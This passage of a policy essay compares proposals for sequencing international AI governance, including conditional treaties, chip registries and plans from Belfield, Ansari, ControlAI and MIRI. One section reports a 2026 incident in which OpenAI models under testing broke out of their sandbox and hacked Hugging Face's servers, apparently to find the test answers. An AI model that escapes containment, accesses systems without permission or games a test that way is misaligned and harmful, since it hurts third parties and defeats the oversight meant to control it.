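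Leicht's other example is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. He admires it because it dealt with one danger from one country and won broad support. China and Russia joined the US-led effort, and Iran mostly complied. He compares it favourably with wider efforts against nuclear proliferation, during which Israel, India and Pakistan acquired weapons.

The deal depended on the wider efforts, so the comparison is unfair to them. The inspectors who checked Iran's compliance came from the IAEA, which had spent decades developing its methods. Iran had already accepted obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the negotiators did not have to argue from scratch about whether it was allowed to build a bomb. Without these older institutions, the governments would have had to create an inspectorate during a confrontation. Leicht himself calls the deal preventive and concedes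 that it did not last, as the United States withdrew in 2018.

The Chernobyl accident is a clearer case of a fast reaction. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and in September states adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which Maas and Villalobos recommend as a model for AI. The accident gave states the motive to negotiate, and they did so at the IAEA, which was almost thirty years old and provided the experts and meeting rooms. Five months is very quick for a treaty, and it is hard to imagine governments matching it without an existing institution to work through.

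These cases don't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement. Leicht chose two successes, and Chernobyl is a third. A proper test would also count the crises after which governments did nothing, and those are much easier to forget.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Preparing a proposal is a bet that an opening will come and that the proposal will suit it. As an illustration, let p be the chance of a political opening, q the chance that the preparation still fits when the opening comes, G the gain from having it ready rather than improvising, and C its cost. Preparing pays if

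p × q × G > C

If p is 0.2, q is 0.5, G is 100 and C is 5, the expected gain is 10, twice the cost. If rapid change in AI lowers q to 0.25, the expected gain falls to 5 and only equals the cost. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they help show where the disagreement lies.

Leicht objects to elaborate plans because q, the chance that a plan still fits, is small for them. Suppose a detailed design for an agency would be worth 200 if states adopted it, costs 5 to prepare, and has only a 0.1 chance of still fitting. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 4, which is less than its cost. A short agreement on one subject might be worth only 30, but if it costs 1 and has a 0.6 chance of fitting, its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = 3.6, well above its cost. This supports preparing narrow proposals, even though the agency would be worth far more if states adopted it.

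Chesterman and Hall could reply that the formula leaves out what an institution does before any crisis, such as agreeing on methods for testing models or training regulators in poorer countries. If that work is worth 2, the agency's total rises to 6 and it passes too. They could add that an existing agency might prevent the crisis, which a document held in reserve cannot do. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an early institution would do useful work in quiet years or be ignored by the great powers, as Leicht expects.

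The expected gain also depends on the number of openings. Leicht expects several. If three possible openings each have an independent 0.2 chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 0.49, which raises the expected gain in the first example from 10 to about 24. G should also include any harm that preparation avoids. Ilya Sutskever, the head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned of such harm when he supported tools for slowing AI development but said that "a bad implementation can make things worse" (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*).

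### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

States can also commit now and act later. They would agree on what should happen if AI reaches a certain point, without having to agree on whether it will. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty of this kind.

Oversight would begin when a developer uses more than a set amount of compute to train a model. AI institutes would set and revise this threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures of risk. A pause would follow if the institutes found that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

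Developers would open models above the compute threshold to public auditors, who would see some or all of the inner workings and test the models at intervals during development. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below stated levels. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses, and governments would track chips and inspect sites. The institutes would judge the risk, but each state would have to enforce the pause. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective, and they would not exempt even an international research laboratory.

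The proposal answers part of Leicht's case. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on what evidence would change their minds, and a revisable threshold should survive changes in the technology better than a fixed rule. Fist and Khan similarly argue that much of the disagreement about automated AI research comes from different forecasts, so people who disagree for that reason might be able to accept the same concrete threshold.

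Choosing a threshold is difficult. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no figure and call for more research. The test for unacceptable risk is even vaguer. The UK's AI institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may also be no help to somebody trying to make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues describe a promising approach from the researcher Luca Righetti, who suggests starting with evidence that would convince almost any policymaker and working backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

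It also matters which country's institute decides. The most intrusive tests need security clearance, so each institute may be able to run them only on its own country's models, and other institutes would have to accept its results. A pause on an American company would then depend on an American agency, which answers to a government that wants to win the AI race. China had no official national institute at the time, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

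A conditional treaty does not remove the incentive problem. The state whose company first reaches the trigger will usually be the leader, which has the most to lose from a pause. Leicht counts conditional commitments among the early measures he expects to fail. Scholefield and colleagues partly concede his point, accepting that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore recommend compulsory incident reporting as groundwork, so that evidence of harm reaches the public and builds support for the treaty.

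Promises to stop if the other side stops can also fail because each side waits for the other to go first. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust they may stop, but better monitoring can at first make this less likely, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. If states behave the same way, a trigger that binds both to stop at the same moment is safer than two promises to stop once the other has.

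### The Hugging Face incident

Both theories faced something close to a test in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI had been measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block them. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that linked the test environment to the outside, moved through the company's research systems to the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According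 to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), the models also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

Congress reacted within two days. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order measures up to a full shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. This is a national version of the conditional approach, because Congress would create the power now and the government would use it only after a trigger. Cybersecitalia's *Il 'caso' OpenAI spinge il Congresso a correre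 ai ripari* describes a second bill, which would require independent safety checks before companies deploy their most powerful systems. Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's announcement.

These ideas were still not law in early December. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that legislators were still preparing bills, including the outline of one that would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks. At a hearing on 2 December, Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing law fell short before adding to it. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Leicht makes the same argument about treaties. Yet existing law has at least one obvious gap, because the main US statute against hacking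 requires intent, and in many of the reported incidents no human had asked the AI system to break in anywhere.

The executive branch changed less after the incident than the dates might suggest. Trump had already signed an order on voluntary early access to frontier models on 2 June, a committee chairman said at a hearing (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The resulting testing framework was ready by 4 August, after the incident (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). The clearest new step was a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, which provides for internal and external reviews of their technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Two weeks later, senators from both parties were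 still asking the administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The timing, narrow subject and two-party format are close to what Leicht predicted, although it is hard to say how much the July incident contributed to the agreement. Companies went further than governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models (Fortune, 2026).

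### The open letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to control it, and said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate at which AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the letter did not call for an immediate pause.

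So the letter was an argument for early preparation, published when concern was unusually high. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quoted supportive company statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fist and Khan wrote in response to the letter. The letter had no comparable effect on federal policy. Neither the June order nor the September accord set out to build tools for pacing, and the channel with China is for handling incidents. When Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the idea as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that a company frightened by its own models was free to slow down by itself. In saying so, Sacks ignored the letter's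 main point, that companies under competitive pressure will not slow down alone.

The summer's events supported Leicht's position more than that of Chesterman and Hall, at least in the United States. A widely reported incident and a plea from industry leaders did not persuade the US government to support an international institution. But Leicht's alternative did not do especially well either. Legislators had proposals ready within days, and one senator had his ready beforehand, but none had become law by early December. The missing factor in the formula was p, the opening itself, which better drafting would not have supplied.

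The incident may have been too small to count. It killed nobody, and the known victims were technology companies. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater warned that it might take AI "killing people" before anyone tried to curb it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. He may be right. But if every crisis that fails to produce an agreement can be dismissed afterwards as too small, the theory can never be proved wrong. Its supporters should say in advance how much damage is needed, and whether governments could still control the problem by then.

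Chesterman and Hall also worried about timing, fearing that public concern would fade before anyone used it. Five months after the incident, it had not faded. Hostility to AI featured prominently in the November midterm elections, and House Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Leicht imagined an opening as a night of crisis diplomacy, with tired leaders choosing the shortest text available. But if Congress does act in 2027, it will have had half a year and an election to prepare, enough time to consider something more ambitious.

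## What step-by-step plans have been proposed?

Several authors have proposed full sequences, from steps that companies or governments could take immediately to a permanent international regime. Comparing the plans shows what each step depends on, which is easy to miss in an argument for a single institution. Most plans describe the steps in far more detail than the conditions for moving from one to the next.

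### Companies first

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short early example by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then senior leaders at the company. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Companies would first voluntarily follow some of the rules that an international agency might one day impose. Individual countries would then adopt those rules, and eventually an authority like the IAEA would inspect and audit any project above a set level of capability or compute. The leading developers would also coordinate their work. Governments could merge many of the projects into one, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

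The post doesn't explain why a government would turn voluntary rules into law or let foreign inspectors in. Companies did take the first step, most visibly with the Seoul safety commitments. Agreeing to limit the pace of development is harder. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 law firm analysis, warns that US competition law may treat a deal between rivals to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. A company can slow down by itself, but a joint limit would probably need the government's involvement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a later document, relies more on the US government, which has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

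### Institutions that grow out of national rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) is the most detailed plan for extending what already exists. Belfield wrote it in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. Its four parts overlap in time. Governments would regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency would make those national rules consistent and check that countries apply them. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to submit to the agency by preventing those that fail its checks from importing large numbers of the best AI chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train the most powerful models together.

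The national rules apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each of their four phases tightens a duty that some governments had already begun to impose. Companies would first have to notify the government of a large run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. They would also have to describe their security at first and meet fixed standards later. (In 2024 no company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a hostile state.) Governments would initially require reports on large data centres, then detailed usage records and inspections. Companies would at first run safety tests and report the results, but later a regulator would use the tests to decide whether they may release a model.

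The path to the agency has five phases. AI institutes first test the models due in 2025, then share data, staff and methods through their international network. In the third phase, governments use the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and common standards, ideally with a permanent secretariat to continue the work between meetings. Monitoring starts in the fourth phase. At first it mainly involves checking that companies have published what they promised and comparing it with the findings of outside testers. Inspectors don't enter data centres until the fifth phase, and they might check only a random sample of chips for tampering, to protect companies' trade secrets.

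In this plan, each step can begin only once the previous one has produced something usable. Institutes have no best practice to share until they have tested some models, and an agency has nothing to monitor until governments have agreed on standards. Belfield also uses this order to answer critics who say that governments disagree too much about AI risk to found an agency, arguing that testing would give governments evidence to settle the disagreement. That may be true of undecided governments, but even the Hugging Face incident did not persuade the US government.

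The Secure Chips Agreement has four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. They establish a chain of custody, so that the last recorded owner is responsible for a chip that goes missing, and audit the registry at random.
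3. They require security features on the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm where a chip is.
4. They withhold advanced chips from states that the agency has not found compliant.

Belfield expects the threat of losing access to work because chips go out of date within months or a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Few products would need to be controlled this way, since the relevant chips make up less than 1% of even high-end chips. The best feature of this sequence is that governments can wait to decide whether to take the last step. A registry and audits would already help the United States and its allies enforce their present export controls, and they keep the fourth phase available. The agreement would create resentment, however. Belfield accepts that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object to a divide between states that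 are allowed the chips and those that are not.

The allied project is the only part with an explicit test for continuing. Governments and companies would agree on a pilot, buy the next generation of chips and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster and face the same decision every year or two. Later they would sell the best chips first, or only, to the joint project, which would draw in the remaining private and national efforts. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and the United States kept the greatest influence and benefit. The cost would also be similar, since a training run of 10²⁹ operations, which would be possible by 2030 on 2024 trends, would need hundreds of billions of dollars.

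If all four parts succeeded, the world would have something like the regime for nuclear energy, with safe development, little misuse and widely shared benefits. The plan is weakest on China. Belfield thinks China is more likely to be outside the agency than in it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and American fear of espionage. Inspections would then reassure the allies about one another, but the main protection against a dangerous Chinese project would be a shortage of chips. The allies would also wait until they had a commanding lead before offering China an agreement. China would then get poor terms, as in the earlier racing example, and might prefer to keep trying to catch up.

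Amodei proposed a similar club in a June 2026 essay. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. As well as meeting safety standards, members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Under Belfield's agreement, a government could in principle earn access to chips by passing inspections, whatever its political system. Amodei's terms would require some governments to change how they rule, so China would be even less likely to join.

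### Layers that follow the technology

Belfield treats the order mainly as a matter of institutions, while Ansari (2026) starts with the engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware, from methods already in use to ideas nobody has tried to build, and sorts the practical ones into three layers.

The domestic layer relies on records that cloud companies already keep, identity checks on their customers, and licences for large amounts of compute. In the bilateral layer, states such as the United States and China track the location of chips and control exports. The multilateral layer supports a treaty with a verification body and needs chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, and physical inspections. Ansari would move up a layer only when the technology is ready. If a rule depends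 on a device that does not exist yet, governments should fund the research and delay the rule, because an unenforceable mandate damages the regulator's credibility.

The methods that a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the necessary chip features, and about four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme that started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Such a programme is possible because a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, so their governments can insist on new features. But chipmaking is spreading, and developers are learning to train models with less compute or across scattered sites. Ansari estimates that the programme will remain possible until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates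 are rough judgements, but if they are about right, research for the last layer has to begin before governments have finished the first.

One diagram in the paper presents the layers as a sequence, each a foundation for the next, while the policy advice is to build international frameworks in parallel with domestic rules and to start work on common chip registries immediately. The two are compatible because governments would prepare the layers together but put them into use one after another.

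Ansari compares the layers to nuclear governance, which supposedly moved from bilateral US-Soviet agreements to the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dates don't support this comparison well, because the IAEA and the treaty both came before the superpowers limited their own missiles. The order may still suit AI, but justifying it requires a better argument than this precedent.

The bilateral layer is the weak point. It mixes measures that two states might agree on, such as confirming where chips are, with export controls that one state imposes on the other. Export controls can work without China's consent, but they do little to prepare China for a treaty. Ansari also rates the ability to remotely disable another country's chips as a strong fit for bilateral enforcement, but concedes that states would see it as an attack on their sovereignty.

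Even the domestic layer is weaker than its maturity rating suggests. Ansari found that governments in the EU, the United States and Britain relied on companies' own figures for training compute. A developer could in theory hide a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² each. Cloud companies would have to pool their records to detect this, and as rivals they have little wish to.

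### National bans first

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023), of the campaign group ControlAI, called voluntary commitments from AI companies inappropriate and insufficient, and proposed a worldwide cap on training compute and a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) then set out a three-phase plan.

In Phase 0, Safety, countries should immediately introduce laws and institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. If this works, nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions that keep those controls from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers use the time to learn how to measure intelligence properly and design AI that is safe from the start, with the goal of powerful AI under human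 control.

Since superintelligence might arrive before a treaty, it makes sense to ban it first and build the treaty afterwards, and a government can bind the companies on its own territory without waiting for other countries. But Phase 0 has to work before Phase 1 creates the institutions needed to sustain it. A country that bans first cannot be sure that its rivals have done the same, and it falls behind if they have not. By Fearon's reasoning, governments with a strong incentive to cheat will keep to a limit only if cheating can be detected quickly. The plan is therefore weakest at the beginning, unless the few countries that host frontier developers act at almost the same time.

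Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) includes a plan for controlling compute that reverses this order. By the fourth step, AI chips can already report how much computation they perform, and they begin reporting to an international agency as well as to their original custodian. The agency and the participating states then agree on limits, which become law in each state. This sequence avoids a ban that nobody can check, but leaves developers without an international limit while engineers build the reporting system.

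### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is even more pessimistic about superintelligence than ControlAI is. Its leaders argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty of fifteen articles.

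The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Belfield's national rules would start at a level a hundred times higher.

Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take two years to reach the ceiling, so smaller groups are slow enough to leave unmonitored. The agreement would also restrict research towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the ceiling. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, then after just over four years a training run at MIRI's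 ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations at the start.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Amendments would need the council's consensus, so either country could block them. A technical body could revise definitions and methods more quickly, subject to the council's veto. This would avoid the deadlock over technical lists that has troubled the Wassenaar Arrangement.

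To leave, a state would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after that, the other members could act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* mentions sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrowly targeted cyber and military operations. Few governments would accept such terms lightly, so the steps leading to signature matter.

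Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in an appendix, which they call a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". It has six stages.

Stage One begins with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare or elections. The declaration builds on the two countries' 2024 understanding that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both governments also begin to track chips and research, publish limited figures, fund early work on verification and sound out other interested states.

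In Stage Two, senior officials set up secure channels with each other. Once a year, each state confidentially tells the other the purpose and abilities of its most consequential AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of the data centres. Neither shares its algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The two states also notify each other of large training runs and deployments. Other countries can start voluntary disclosures in the same format, so that the bilateral arrangement becomes the template for a wider one.

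In Stage Three, the United States and China negotiate the actual limits, including the training ban, the research restrictions and the transfer of chips to monitored sites. At the same time, they test ways to check chip use. The agreement takes effect in Stage Four. In Stage Five, governments and researchers use the halt to work out how to develop superintelligence safely and how to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Stage Six puts those solutions into practice.

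Another appendix sets a timetable for finding existing chips once the agreement takes effect:

| Clusters to register (measured in H100s) | Deadline | Time the smallest cluster in the group needs to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The deadlines fall just before the smallest cluster in each group could finish a banned run. But larger clusters are faster, and a hidden group of 5,000 chips could reach the ceiling in little more than two days, about a week before the deadline for finding it, so the preparation in the earlier stages is essential. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement starts. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000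 and a million H100s into China, and those will be harder to find than chips with ordinary sales records.

The appendix on stages gives no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, beyond stating that governments will do more as their political will grows. The conditions for ending the halt are clearer, although still open to debate. They might include several years of success in alignment research (work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong protection against misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project.

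The hardest move is from Stage Two to Stage Three. Declarations, secure channels and notices are easy to adopt, and a government can stop them at any time. In Stage Three, the United States would have to negotiate away its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and both states would have to accept foreign inspectors with continuing access to their chips. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to halt. They believe leaders would agree if they understood the danger, but little in the first two stages would teach them about it. Public opinion might help. The version presented at a 2026 conference cites a statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

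### Where the plans agree and disagree

The table also lists the three steps Amodei proposed in September 2026, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises them.

| Plan | First step | First parties | When verification enters | When binding limits enter | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary rules | AI companies | With the international authority, at the end | When individual countries adopt the rules | None given |
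| Belfield | National rules and model testing | The United States and its allies | Phase 4 of the agency; inspections in Phase 5 | National rules first; chip denial in the last phase of the chip agreement | "Years or decades" |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws against uncontrollable AI | Individual countries | International oversight in Phase 1 | Phase 0 | 20 years without superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Joint declaration | The United States and China | Research in Stage One, tests in Stage Three, full use in Stage Four | Stage Four | No dates for the stages; the halt could last decades |
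| Ansari | Records and customer checks at cloud companies | Individual countries | Company data first; treaty-grade methods in the third layer | National law first; a treaty in the third layer | Six to eight years or more for the third layer |
| Amodei | Outside reviewers inside companies | AI companies | Step 1 | Shared standards among democracies, then global agreements | Global agreements "eventually" |

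Every plan starts with a step that needs no treaty, and the plans that include international inspectors bring them in late. Authors with very different aims also support registering or tracking chips. Belfield wants a chip registry to enforce export controls and perhaps one day reward safe countries. Scher and colleagues list chip tracking among the things governments could do today to prepare for a halt. Ansari wants common registry standards now because better verification will depend on them. This agreement is decent evidence that a registry would be useful under several possible futures, but the three proposals are not independent, since their authors draw on the same literature and Ansari cites Belfield directly.

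The disagreements are larger. Belfield's agency must promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, and the allied project might train a model with 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times MIRI's ceiling. Even the thresholds would move in opposite directions. Belfield would raise the threshold for national rules so that they keep covering only a handful of the largest systems. Aguirre's agency could lower its limit as algorithms improve, so that models just below it do not become more dangerous. Governments could therefore agree to measure training compute in the same way and still disagree about every later revision to the thresholds.

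The plans also clearly contradict each other on China's role. China is a founding member of the council in MIRI's agreement, but in Belfield's plan it is mainly a country to keep away from advanced chips. A government cannot easily pursue both approaches fully. Scher and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. Their list of steps for today includes both setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing and keeping advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries, and China might well see the second step as hostile.

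On joint development, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* falls between Belfield and MIRI. A protocol to the proposed convention would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk AI would need no coordinated rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and extremely risky ones would remain banned until adequate safety measures existed. This approach avoids having to predict dates, but somebody would have to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone trains it. The pause in the conditional treaty from Scholefield and colleagues has the same difficulty.

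The plans also make very different assumptions about how much time is available. Belfield finds it reassuring that nuclear institutions took decades to develop. Ansari replies that AI is moving too fast for that, and the chip window, if the estimate is right, would close long before a decades-long process could finish. Scher and colleagues add that delay lets chips spread more widely and makes secret state facilities more likely. Belfield's critics are more convincing about timing, but the fact that a slow plan would be too late doesn't make a faster one feasible.

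### What events have overtaken

Belfield's plan builds on the institutions of 2024, several of which have since changed. In the United States, its national rules relied on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before Belfield posted the paper, and the federal measures of 2026 were voluntary. A later administration could restore compulsory reporting, but the plan's national foundation is now weaker in the United States, where it matters most.

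The summits have also become less frequent. Belfield expected one every six to twelve months, but the gaps have grown from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine, then twelve, and will reach sixteen by the Geneva meeting in June 2027. With their broader agenda, the summits could still host a discussion of thresholds, but they are a poor place to draft the standards that an agency would monitor. Britain's AI institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests models by agreement with companies and has no legal power to demand access. Its testing work has survived better than the political process that was supposed to turn the results into standards.

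Technical developments may also undermine the assumptions behind these plans. Belfield acknowledged that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less compute or across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across several continents, though these are small by frontier standards and it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with frontier models. Some newer models also improve by using more compute when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not restrict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this threatens their own thresholds and say that the technical situation could get worse if governments wait.

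The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 brings part of MIRI's sequence a little closer to happening, because it resembles the secure communications in Stage Two. It falls well short of the yearly disclosures and notices of training runs that Stage Two also includes, and Trump's view that America is winning makes Stage Three look remote.

The assumption that allies trust Washington may have weakened the most. Belfield's chip agreement and joint project depend on allies believing that the United States will share the benefits, and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models gave them reason to doubt it. Belfield had concluded that if the United States refused to share anything, it would probably have to build a more expensive project alone, and the allies might start their own with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and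 Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield considered this a poor second choice for the allies, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

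## Who should begin: single countries, democracies, the United States and China, or everyone?

A few countries hold most of the world's AI computing power, so the reach of any agreement depends heavily on who joins first. The United States has roughly 75% of global capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The United States could therefore regulate about three-quarters of the world's AI compute on its own. Adding the EU would raise that to about 80%, while adding China instead would raise it to about 90%. Coverage favors starting with the United States and China, but either could refuse to agree, other countries could reject what the two decide, and a country with a small share of the world's compute can still cause a disaster.

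### National law first

The best reason for starting with national law is that each government would have to carry out an AI treaty at home. If states promised to inspect large training runs, each would need inspectors who understand training, a legal definition of a large run and the power to enter a data centre. A country that already regulates its own developers would have most of this, and would know which of its rules had failed.

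National governments can also impose penalties. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Aditya Sinha adds, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would choose and contract its own evaluators. The blogger thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but found that the companies were not giving them all the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require this access, although legislators would still have to decide what a company may keep secret.

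The main objection to starting with national laws is that they may entrench differences between countries. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would give large developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours. If an American AI system attacked a British hospital, the British government might know within a day, while the developer could wait two more weeks before telling the US government. Each deadline may suit its purpose, but once companies have built reporting systems around them and regulators have hired staff, each government has a reason to defend its own deadline in later talks.

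A treaty can work even if countries' laws set different reporting deadlines, because states could agree to forward whatever reports they receive. Different definitions are harder to reconcile. If one law covers models based on training compute and another based on capabilities, two regulators may disagree about whether a model is covered. Legislators who want to make a later treaty easier should therefore prioritize common definitions and units over identical duties.

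Some critics also worry that large companies will capture the rules. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Le Pogam also objected that Amodei had written a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Both objections are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers, but they do little to support starting internationally, because companies can lobby an international body too, and voters have less influence over one.

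### Britain's reverse order

Britain plans to seek international principles before it passes a dedicated AI law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described this plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators, and it still has no timetable for an AI bill.

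Burnham wants the principles to take the form of a "Manchester Compact". Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India, and hopes for agreement at the group's summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

1. AI follows human intentions, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
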